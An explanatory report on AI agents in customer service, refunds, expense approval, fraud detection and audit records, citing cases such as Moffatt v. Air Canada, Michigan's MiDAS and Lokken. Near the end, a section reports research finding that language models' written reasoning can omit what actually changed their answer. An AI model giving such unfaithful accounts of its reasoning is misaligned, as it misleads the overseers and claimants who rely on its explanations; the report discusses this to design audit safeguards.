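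The experiment tested only the mixed arrangement, which had an unexpected benefit. When workers had AI support, ratings for their ordinary chats rose by 0.09 points and those chats became about 2% shorter. Wang and colleagues found that these workers switched away from ordinary chats less often, and concluded that the AI freed some of the workers' attention.

Pay may also have played a part. Workers could earn a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but Alibaba paid for AI-eligible chats by volume alone, so workers with several chats open had a financial reason to focus on the ordinary ones. A company that wants careful supervision should reward it, or at least not pay workers more for focusing on other chats.

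The advantage of mixed roles may shrink as agents take on more work. At Taobao, the estimated gain was small but applied to 94% of chats, so it outweighed the larger loss in ratings on the other 6%. If both effects stayed the same size, the loss would outweigh the gain once the AI handled more than about 18% of chats. This threshold is rough, because a better agent would also change the size of the loss. Still, a company may need to reconsider the arrangement as its agent's share of chats grows, perhaps by rotating workers through supervision shifts so that nobody handles angry customers all week.

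### Wrongful refusals and invented policies

Spending limits protect the shop's money, but an agent that refused every refund request would never trigger one. An agent could also promise a customer a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow, which the shop would later refuse to pay.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied less than a week later, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

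Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

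PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the Air Canada chatbot's answer as an invented policy. The tribunal's decision doesn't establish how the error arose, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the type of chatbot. A language model may have made up the rule, or someone may have written a wrong answer into a script.

Moffatt sent the airline's staff a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and in February 2023 an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund. Handing a case to a person therefore isn't enough if that person can only repeat the written policy. Staff also need the authority to honor a mistaken promise, at least up to a set amount. Honoring this one would have cost the airline less than the tribunal's order did.

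In May 2026, a court in Hamm, Germany, took a similar view of chatbots in an advertising case, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association. A cosmetic treatment company's chatbot had wrongly described the company's two managing doctors as medical specialists, a claim that had never appeared on its website. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, but the court treated the answers as the company's own conduct, partly because the company had easily stopped them with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court gave permission to appeal.

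In the same month, the Munich court LG München I (2026) held an operator responsible for false statements about businesses in its search engine's AI-generated summaries. In the United States, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) had found no similar decision by June. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents companies that develop or use AI from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

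A shop can reduce errors by having its agent take every statement about refunds from the current policy and show the customer the relevant passage. If no passage covers the request, the agent should pass it to a person instead of guessing. A person should also decide when the customer disputes the facts behind a refusal. Many customers won't object when a small refund is wrongly refused, so the shop should check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

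### California's 15-minute rule

From January 1, 2027, many customers in California will have a legal right to ask for a person. Governor Newsom signed the law, AB 1609, in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces its text. The law applies to customers whose account address is in California, when they deal with private businesses that sell goods or services and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally.

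The law bans these businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person could be misled, the business must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial. The business must also give customers a simple way to request a person during regular business hours, wherever it provides customer service.

After such a request, the business must make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

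- connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes
- offer a specific appointment, within one business day, for a person to call or connect with the customer.

It must also try to keep any later wait to 15 minutes and the total waiting time to one hour. The 15-minute rule doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

The original bill would have required a connection within five minutes. According to GovTech, lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour, and 15 minutes was the compromise. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, complained in a letter that an earlier draft covered free services and left unclear which customers counted as Californian. The final law excludes services with a free option and uses the account address to determine where a customer lives.

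A business can be fined up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. If a court counted 100 ignored requests as separate violations, the maximum would be $995,000. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who can't reach a person can't sue under it. A single long wait may not break the law, because commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance are enough to meet the good faith requirement.

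Hospitals are exempt for communications about care, billing and prior authorization. Insurers aren't on the list of exemptions, so a large health insurer's chatbot may be covered even when a hospital's is not.

A chat can go wrong well before the time limit. The average chat in the Alibaba experiment lasted less than eight minutes, so a 15-minute wait for a person could be almost twice as long as a typical chat. The appointment option allows much longer delays. A shop that wants to resolve problems before customers become angry will have to hand them to a person faster than the law requires, and often before they ask for one.

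The law also doesn't require the person to have the authority to grant a refund, so a business could comply by connecting customers to someone who can only repeat the chatbot's refusal.

Software vendors are preparing for the new rule. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This makes handovers cheaper for the shop, but Zendesk earns more when its AI finishes the conversation itself.

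## What may an AI system approve in expense reports?

An AI system can approve many small, routine expenses alone, because a finance department can compare the receipt with a card payment and so often has better evidence about an expense than a shop has about a refund. A person should decide when approval depends on why the employee spent the money or which budget should bear the cost. The system also shouldn't control its own policy, its limits or the payment.

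### What an approver has to judge

An approver has to judge whether the spending happened, had a business purpose and fits company policy, and whether the employee charged it to the right budget.

Receipts, invoices and card statements can establish that someone paid, according to The Tax Adviser's *Expenses that could have been substantiated not allowed*. For a company card purchase, the card network, not the employee, supplies the merchant, date and amount. For a reimbursement, the company may have only the receipt, which an employee can now fake with AI.

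Business purpose is harder to prove. OnTarget CPA's *DOs and DON’Ts to help protect your business expense deductions* describes a business owner who deducted nearly $9,000 for "working lunches" and submitted bank statements as evidence. The court held that the statements alone proved neither the purpose of the meals nor her business relationship with the people she ate with. Although that was a tax case, an expense approver has the same problem, because a receipt for four dinners doesn't show whether the guests were clients or relatives.

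Software can check that the employee has added names and a reason, but these are still the employee's own account. A manager may know that the named client was abroad that week. US government travel rules require this kind of knowledge. The official who reviews a claim "must have full knowledge of the employee's activities" (*Agency Travel Accountability Requirements*, Code of Federal Regulations). An AI agent with access to calendars and sales records could also check some of this, so the range of expenses it can safely approve will probably grow.

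Software can apply clear rules well, such as a $60 dinner limit or a ban on alcohol, and it may be more consistent than people. In an example from Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews*, one reviewer approves a seat upgrade, another rejects it and a third approves it to clear the queue, because the policy doesn't mention upgrades. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, has its agent send such cases to a person, who can then add a rule.

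Choosing the right budget for an expense often requires knowledge of the work. Suppose an engineer visits one client but charges the train ticket to another client's project. The ticket is genuine, has a business purpose and fits the policy, but the wrong client may be billed. Ramp's agent doesn't check whether accounting codes are correct, according to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*. A project manager would be more likely to notice the mistake.

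### What current products do

Airwallex's agent approves expenses that it verifies, according to the company's *Admin guide* to using the agent as an approver. It passes an expense to a person if it finds a problem, doesn't support that type of spending or times out. Every approval rule that uses the agent must include a human approver for these exceptions. Approvers and administrators can reject an expense that the agent approved, and the agent can't approve it again if the employee resubmits it.

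Airwallex, a payments company, states that its expense agent "can never be the sole decision-maker". But unless the company using the agent adds another approver, nobody has to review the expenses it verifies, so a mistake may stand even though a person could overturn it.

The agent also doesn't escalate every doubtful case. According to Airwallex's *Admin guide* to the agent's checks, if a company hides a field on the expense form or an employee leaves an optional one blank, the agent tries to infer the missing detail from the receipt and notes, and passes the expense if it still can't tell. If receipts are optional, it checks an uploaded receipt for duplicates but doesn't compare it with the claimed amount, date or merchant. A company could therefore weaken its controls just by simplifying its form.

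Ramp's agent recommends approval, review or rejection. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains that a company can also let it automatically approve clearly compliant expenses, for example those under $1,000 or from certain departments or merchants. Automatic approval may already be on for new businesses that keep Ramp's default workflows. Hiding the agent's recommendations from reviewers doesn't turn off automatic approval, so a company that wants to test the agent first has to change the workflow.

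Both companies describe automatic approvals but leave proposed rejections to people, which matters to an employee who has already paid for a hotel. The federal travel rules further protect employees by requiring an agency to pay the undisputed part of a claim, explain why it refused the rest and tell the employee how to appeal. If a $400 hotel bill includes a disputed $30 movie, the employee gets $370 while the dispute continues.

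Microsoft's Expense Agent, a preview product, reads receipts and prepares monthly reports, which the employee must review before submitting. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens next. According to the FAQ, the agent only creates drafts, another user approves them, and posting to the accounts is manual. The product overview lists submission, approval checks and posting among the agent's automatic steps. A company should test what the agent can do in its own system before relying on either description.

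### Why fewer reviews don't mean fewer errors

Ramp says reviewers using its agent focus on only 10–15% of transactions. It also says early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% while maintaining "99%+ accuracy", but it doesn't explain how it measured accuracy.

The share of expenses that people review measures their workload, but it doesn't show how many violations the agent approves. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 expenses break the policy, and the agent sends 120 expenses, or 12%, to people. If those 120 include 45 of the violations, the agent approves the other five. If they include only 10, it approves 40.

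Two other measures distinguish these cases. Precision is the share of flagged expenses that really break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the agent flags. The better agent has a precision of 38% and a recall of 90%, and the worse one 8% and 20%. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes an expense-monitoring model that the company retrains if either measure falls below a set level in any month. COSO is a group of five American accounting and auditing associations whose internal control framework is widely used by companies. A company can't calculate recall from flagged expenses alone, so people also have to check a sample of those the agent approved.

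A high accuracy figure can mean little when violations are rare. If 1% of expenses break the policy, software that approves everything is 99% accurate. Airwallex reports a 99.4% "alignment rate with human reviewers", which measures agreement rather than correctness. If reviewers rejected only 0.6% of expenses, an agent that approved all of them would score the same. Automation bias can also raise the figure if reviewers see the agent's answer first.

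### Who may set the rules, approve and pay?

Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or system may request, approve and pay the same item. Anyone who could do all three could invent an expense and collect the money. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes assigning different people to authorize a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the related assets. For federal travel, for example, the traveler submits the claim, an approving official reviews it, and a certifying official takes final responsibility for its validity before payment.

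AI makes it important to separate one more duty, setting up the system. An employee who can't approve expenses could get an expense paid by raising the agent's approval limit from $100 to $1,000. COSO therefore recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. In COSO's example of an agent that posts accounting entries automatically, changing the confidence threshold requires approval from several parties and a sample check afterward. COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which a company relaxes its thresholds until too much runs automatically.

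This advice doesn't have the standing of COSO's formal framework. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes the frameworks, which set authoritative expectations, from guidance on how to apply them. A company could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | A policy owner in finance, perhaps with an AI draft | A second person approves it |
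| Change a limit | The policy owner | A second person approves it, and neither has a claim waiting |
| Submit a report | The employee, who checks any AI draft | The agent can't submit alone |
| Approve an expense | The agent within fixed limits, otherwise a manager who knows the work | Nobody approves their own expense or changes the rule while reviewing it |
| Pay | Finance staff or a separate payment system | The payment must match the approved amount |

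In Ramp, an administrator who approves an expense against the agent's advice can choose "Policy is wrong" and immediately apply a suggested new rule, according to *Update your policy on the fly during expense review*. The system then reassesses up to 200 outstanding transactions. Ordinary reviewers can only propose a policy change.

Suppose the administrator approves a friend's $180 seat upgrade and rewrites the rule to allow it. Other employees' upgrades may then pass too, although only one person has considered the change. The feature makes it convenient to correct a bad rule, and a small company may have only one administrator. A larger company could tell administrators to skip the immediate update and send the proposed change to a colleague.

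The policy owner also has to keep the policy that the agent applies consistent with the one that employees read. Ramp stores the two separately and doesn't notify employees when the agent's version changes, so an employee could follow the policy they were given and still have an expense flagged.

### Can one agent prepare and approve the same report?

An agent that prepares, approves and pays an expense report clearly breaks segregation of duties. The case is less clear if the agent prepares and approves the report but can't pay it. GAO's stated aim is that no one individual should control all key aspects of a transaction, and this agent doesn't control the payment. But its approval adds little protection if it relies on its own earlier work.

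An agent might misread an $18.50 taxi receipt as $78.50. If it checks its own figure against a $100 limit, the expense passes. The employee should catch the mistake when checking the draft, but has no financial reason to look closely for an error that pays them $60 too much. Comparing the agent's figure with the card payment would reveal the error immediately.

As with human reviewers, a second agent adds little if it relies on the first one's work. For instance, SAP offers separate agents that create expense reports, validate them and audit them before submission. These checks may save reviewers time, but using separate agents doesn't make them independent approvals. COSO suggests comparing outputs from independent models. For a receipt, this means the second model should read the original image and ideally come from a different developer, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

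The federal travel system offers a simple precedent for an agent that only prepares expense reports. In *GO.gov User Roles and Permissions* (2026), a travel arranger can create an expense report for someone else, while the traveler's role includes submitting it. Microsoft may eventually give an agent a much larger role. *Introducing Expense Agent in Dynamics 365 Business Central* describes the company's goal of one agent that supports employees, approvers and finance teams from receipt to posting.

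A company could allow one agent to prepare and approve a small company-card expense if code outside the model checks the amount against the card record and enforces the limit. The approval then rests partly on evidence that the agent didn't produce. If the expense has no card record, a person or an independent system should approve it.

### A $300 purchase in four parts

Suppose the agent may approve expenses up to $100, and an employee claims a $300 purchase as four expenses of $75. The agent approves each one, so nobody reviews the $300 purchase. As with refunds, the system can also apply the limit to a running total. Deciding which claims to add together is difficult, because honest employees also make many small payments.

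| Claims added together | Split it catches | Honest claims it also stops |
|---|---|---|
| Same card payment | One $300 payment claimed in four parts | A $120 dinner divided equally between two projects |
| Same employee, merchant and day | Four $75 payments in one shop on one day | Two $55 rides with one taxi company |
| Same employee and merchant within seven days | Four $75 payments in one shop on different days | Four $30 breakfasts at a hotel |
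| Same employee and category within seven days | Four $75 payments in different shops | Three $40 dinners on a business trip |
| All employees, same merchant and day | Four colleagues claiming $75 each | Four $75 train tickets to the same meeting |

The seven-day merchant rule is a reasonable starting point. If the employee submits the claims one at a time, the system approves the first $75 claim but sends the second to a person because it brings the total to $150. It should send the remaining claims to a person too. The reviewer should see the whole group, including the claim already paid, and ask for an explanation before suspecting fraud.

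Each review costs $4, and stopping the last three claims saves $225 if the company would have refused the purchase. The rule therefore pays for itself even if only one in 56 reviewed groups is a purchase the company would have refused. That calculation leaves out the annoyance to honest travelers, so the company could exempt meals and fares on approved trips and set a total limit for each trip instead.

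Ordinary code should add up the expenses. Ramp's agent evaluates each expense individually and can use recent history as context, so it may notice a purchase split across several expenses, but that is a weaker check than a fixed total. COSO advises companies to consider whether simpler, rule-based automation would be more reliable than generative AI for a given task.

Splitting a purchase can also avoid receipt checks. The Miami Herald explains that US tax rules generally require documentary evidence for certain expenses of $75 or more. If a company used the same cutoff, a $300 purchase split into five $60 claims would not need receipts. Airwallex's agent skips receipt verification below the company's cutoff, even if the written policy requires a receipt. The company should therefore apply its receipt requirement to the combined total as well as to each claim.

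## What should follow a fraud flag?

A fraud flag marks a case as suspicious but does not establish that fraud occurred. Most flags can be false even when the detector is good, because honest claims vastly outnumber dishonest ones. A payer should therefore respond to a flag by asking a question, and should accuse someone or take money back only after a person has examined the evidence and found fraud.

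### Why most flags can be false

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims (all invented figures). It flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged claims are fraudulent.

If the detector caught every fraud, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent would rise only from 15% to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. A second detector also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, as with a second reviewer. With the same error rates, it would flag about 106 of the 585 claims again, and 81 of those (77%) would be fraudulent. But if the insurer acted only on claims flagged twice, it would miss 19 frauds instead of 10.

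### Responses in proportion to the evidence

A 15% chance of fraud justifies a question, which costs an honest customer a few minutes. An accusation on the same evidence would wrong 495 people. The response should become more serious only as the evidence does:

| Response | When to use it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | The flag alone is enough | The question is specific and neutral |
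| Hold the payment | A specific fact is in doubt and the money would be hard to recover | The hold covers only the disputed amount and has an end date |
| Refer to an investigator | The answer is missing or conflicts with the records | The investigator can clear the claim as well as pursue it |
| Accuse, penalize or recover money | A person has found fraud | The claimant gets written reasons and can appeal before collection starts |

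In the notice, the payer should explain what it doubts, which document would settle the matter and when the answer is due. A customer who learns that her repair invoice is dated two days before the accident can ask the garage to correct the date if it was mistyped, but she can't act on a message that only says her claim is "under review". The payer can disclose the disputed fact without revealing how its fraud detector works.

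Failing to reply is weak evidence of fraud, because people move house and miss emails. If nobody answers, the payer can try another channel and then close the claim as unproven, with the option to reopen it, but it shouldn't record a finding of fraud.

Like any other escalation, a hold needs a deadline. An insurer might allow ten business days, or fewer if the law requires faster payment. The system would then release the money unless a named person had recorded a specific reason to extend the hold. Without a deadline, flagged claims can stay unresolved. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that, according to a state audit, Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Fraudsters targeted pandemic benefits on a large scale, so many of those claims may have deserved refusal, but any honest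 claimants were still waiting.

### MiDAS

The same agency had earlier gone straight from flags to penalties. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), launched in October 2013, could take a case from the first flag to a seized tax refund with no person involved. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, a lawsuit against the agency's contractors and staff, a 2020 order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the system worked.

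When employers' wage records conflicted with a person's claim for benefits, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they didn't answer in time, the system found that they had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of fixed rules, and had no way to assess intent.

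Some of the conflicts arose because employers reported wages by quarter and the agency averaged them over the whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her average is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages during the eight weeks when she earned nothing. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's progress report on cases that had some staff involvement, reports that this averaging was a factor in 72% of the reversals. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice.

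The questionnaire gave no facts about the suspected fraud and didn't warn that not responding would lead to a fraud finding. A consulting company, CSG, had advised the agency to make the form clearer and to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. But under this plan, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system but not to agree with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

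People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095 in benefits. The agency had posted the notices to her online account, but she had stopped reading its messages because she no longer received benefits. If a person didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had the person's tax refunds intercepted. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

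An appeal didn't always stop collection. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 and, although he protested on time, took his tax refund in June 2015, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Three months later, the agency accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it then returned his money.

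Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The most quoted error rate, 93%, comes from an early review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final review covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. According to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had handled after the computer started the case.

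In most of the reversed cases, people hadn't intended fraud but had still received benefits they weren't entitled to. The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff could also apply the same logic trees as MiDAS, so a person's involvement didn't guarantee an independent judgment.

Michigan Public reports that the fund receiving the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

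By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could also seek damages from the state for due process violations. The state then agreed to a separate $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). According to Bridge Michigan, about 3,200 people share it, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all receive more than they had lost. The group is small because people had only six months to sue after the state first took their money, so Bauserman's September 2015 suit came too late for anyone whose money the state had first taken before that March.

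The federal lawsuit was less successful. In 2023, an appeals court granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and at least 30 days to protest before they lost any money, and no earlier ruling clearly made those procedures unlawful. The court didn't decide whether the notices were good enough. It distinguished the case from ones in which a government cuts off ongoing welfare payments, which requires a hearing first. These constitutional rules bind public agencies, not shops or private insurers.

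Michigan has since banned fraud findings based "solely" on discrepancies that a computer identifies. As in the state laws on health claim denials, the word "solely" could still allow findings where a person merely confirms the computer's answer.

### Bias in choosing whom to check

Harm can begin with the choice of whom to investigate. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Officials often demanded that families repay a whole year's benefits over a minor mistake, which pushed thousands of families into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

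Removing nationality from a fraud model may not be enough to prevent discrimination, because income, postcode or family size can partly stand in for it. A payer should compare how often the model flags honest people in different groups. If it flags 5% of honest claims in one district and 10% in another, an honest claim in the second district is twice as likely to lead to an unjustified investigation.

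### Forged receipts and damage photos

Customers can use image generators to add a dent to a photo of a car or make a receipt for a meal that never took place. There seem to be no independent figures on how often this happens. The British insurer Aviva (2026) reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images but gives no count. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) found that one in three US consumers would consider digitally altering a claim image or document. Verisk sells fraud detection, and its survey didn't measure how many people had done this.

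The most specific numbers come from AppZen, which sells expense-auditing software. AI-made receipts rose from 0% of the fakes it detected in March 2025 to 70.8% in mid-May 2026. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* gives the underlying count as 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming a total of $148,143. The 71% is a share of detected fake receipts, not of all expense fraud as the headline says. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief calls fake receipts "an extremely small percentage" of the total. The average fake claimed about $100, which supports his warning that fraudsters aim below automatic approval limits.

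There is better evidence on whether people can recognize such forgeries. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people without forensic training a mix of real and AI-generated evidence photos. Participants were right 64.8% of the time, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. They missed 29% of the fake receipts and wrongly rejected 51% of the real ones, often because of creases and warping that are normal on thermal paper. For photos of car damage, they missed 28% of the fakes and rejected 38% of the real ones.

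If 1% of 10,000 receipts were fake, reviewers with these error rates would catch 71 fakes and wrongly reject about 5,080 genuine receipts. The participants knew that some of the images might be fake, so expense reviewers would probably reject far fewer genuine receipts and miss more fakes.

The four AI models in the same study made the opposite mistake. They never called a real image fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator. All four missed the same 39% of the fakes, so asking several models helps less than it seems. The study's models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and its image generators are no longer current.

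Specialized detectors have trouble with documents too. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) set six detectors to wrongly flag 5% of genuine document photos. The best then caught about 59% of the AI-generated ones. In the opening example, such a detector would flag 554 claims, of which 59 (11%) would be fraudulent. On a larger test where guessing would score 50%, the best existing detector averaged 70.2%, but only 51.2% on documents made with GPT-Image-2. It did worse than guessing on edited documents that had been digital from the start, which would include many emailed receipts.

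Professional reviewers may do no better when they rely on appearance. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), three experienced loan reviewers examined bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms in which AI agents had changed the applicant's identity. They gave a valid reason for suspicion in only 14 of 132 judgments (10.6%), and in all 14 the reason involved identifying numbers that didn't match. None of the visual flaws they reported came from the editing. They noticed the mismatch in 9 of 23 cases where it appeared within one document, but in only 5 of 78 where it appeared only between documents. The study is small and comes from a company that sells forgery detection. It included no genuine files, so it can't show how often the reviewers would have suspected honest applicants.

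Some checks still work when a forgery looks perfect. Ordinary software can compare account numbers across documents much more reliably than a tired reviewer can. The payer can also check a claim against evidence the claimant doesn't control, such as a card record, the restaurant's own copy of the bill or a mechanic's inspection of the car.

A claim may be true even if its supporting document is proven to be forged. In a survey for Emburse, another expense software company, some employees said they had used AI to recreate a lost receipt. An employee who does this for a real $40 taxi ride has broken the rules, but the company still owes the fare if its policy covers the ride. The investigator has to decide separately whether the document is genuine, whether the expense occurred and what the employee intended.

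### The fraud that nobody investigates

An insurer that investigates only flagged claims never learns what its detector missed. In the opening example, the insurer records the ten missed frauds as honest claims, so the detector appears to have caught everything. A new detector trained on those records would learn to let similar claims through.

Selective investigation can also make groups with the same fraud rate look different. Suppose two towns each produce 10,000 claims, and 1% of the claims in each are fraudulent. The insurer investigates 2,000 randomly chosen claims from the first town and 500 from the second, and finds 20 frauds and 5. A detector trained on those totals would treat the first town as four times as risky, and the insurer would investigate it even more. Dividing the frauds found by the number of investigations gives the correct 1% for both towns, but only because the insurer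 chose the claims at random within each town.

Published fraud figures have a similar weakness. British insurers detected more than 98,400 fraud-related claims in 2024, 12% more than in 2023, according to ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion*. Fraud may have increased, or insurers may have searched harder. Software that has become better at recognizing AI-made receipts could likewise explain part of AppZen's jump from zero.

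The records can also contain false findings. A detector trained on MiDAS's original decisions would have learned partly to predict who doesn't answer questionnaires. A payer should train only on findings that a person made from evidence, and correct the label whenever it reverses a finding. It should keep withdrawn claims separate, because an honest customer may give up on a small claim when the questions become too much trouble. To estimate how much fraud it misses, it has to investigate a random sample of the claims its detector did not flag.

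## What should an approval record contain?

An approval record should let an outsider work out who or what decided a case, on which evidence and under which rule. It should also log what the software and the reviewer did, because the stated reasons for a decision can be incomplete or wrong.

### One record, field by field

Suppose an insurer covers a spinal injection only after six weeks of physical therapy. Software recommends denying a patient's claim and a physician agrees, but a second physician overturns the denial on appeal. The complete record might look like this (all details are invented):

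| Field | First decision, March 3 | Appeal, April 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Claim form and 22-page chart; the software read no text on page 14, a scan | The same files and the patient's letter |
| Rule | Injection policy, version 7 | Injection policy, version 7 |
| Software | Model version 4.1, instructions version 12 | None |
| Recommendation | Deny, no physical therapy found | None |
| Reason for escalation | Proposed medical denial | Patient's appeal |
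| Reviewer and authority | Dr. A, staff physician, claims up to $10,000 | Dr. B, pain specialist, all appeals |
| Time and pages opened | 2 minutes, software's summary only | 11 minutes, all 22 pages |
| Change to the outcome | None | Denial reversed |
| Final reason | No record of physical therapy | Page 14 records eight weeks of therapy |
| Letter or payment | Denial letter D-3107 | $840, payment P-88214 |

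An auditor who saw only the two final reasons might assume that the patient sent the therapy notes late. The other fields show that the insurer had the notes all along, that the software couldn't read them and that Dr. A never opened the page.

The record should point to a fixed copy of the chart, not the live version. Otherwise, a note the clinic added in April would look like something Dr. A had ignored in March. The software field should include the model's version, instructions and settings, since a change to any of them can change the recommendation.

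An insurer needs to record each reviewer's role and reporting line on the day of the decision, because a name alone doesn't prove that the reviewer was allowed to decide the case. In private employers' health plans, the person who decides an appeal can't be whoever made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and can't defer to the first decision, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs*.

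Refund and expense records need the same fields, but most will be short. If software pays a $30 refund without human review, the record should replace the reviewer's name with the reason nobody reviewed it, including the score, the threshold and the customer's running total at that moment.

### Why a model's explanation isn't enough

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text can leave out what changed the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a failure in which the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't reveal its influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. That figure is too old to apply to current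 models, but an insurer can't assume the problem has gone away.

In a claims file, the hint could be a line saying the insurer denied the patient's previous claim. The model might recommend another denial because of that line and then give a fluent medical reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) similarly warns that in legal work, plausible reasoning can mask biases from the training data.

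*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also notes that a model may keep writing long after it has reached an answer. Explanations of easy, routine claims may therefore be less reliable than explanations of hard ones.

*Position* (2026) describes how to test a model's explanation by changing the factor cited as decisive and running the case again. In the injection case, the insurer would add a readable copy of the therapy notes. If the model still recommended denial, the missing notes weren't the whole reason. If it switched to approval, the notes mattered, though something else may have mattered too. The insurer should run both the original and the changed case several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input, and do so soon after the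 decision, before the vendor withdraws that version of the model.

Ordinary software should keep a separate log of the pages it sent to the model, the results of database searches, the rules it applied and the amounts it compared. This log doesn't prove what caused the model's output, but it can disprove some explanations. If the output includes a claim that the model used the whole chart, but the log has no text from page 14, the claim is false. For a fixed rule, the log comes close to a full explanation, because anyone can rerun the rule and check the result.

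### What a court demanded in *Lokken*

On March 9, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) decided which internal documents UnitedHealth had to give the families suing it over nH Predict:

| Subject | UnitedHealth had to produce | UnitedHealth could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its purpose, design, approval and use, plus its developers' names | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
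| Policies and training | Nursing home claims policies and staff training since 2017 | Policies for facilities where it doesn't use nH Predict |
| Money | Projected savings on care after a hospital stay | General revenue and profit figures |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of staff who recommend such care | Disciplinary files of all other employees of the subsidiary |
| Oversight | The AI review board's documents on nH Predict, its members' names and related government investigations | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
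| Individual cases | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | The same details for everyone involved in the other cases |

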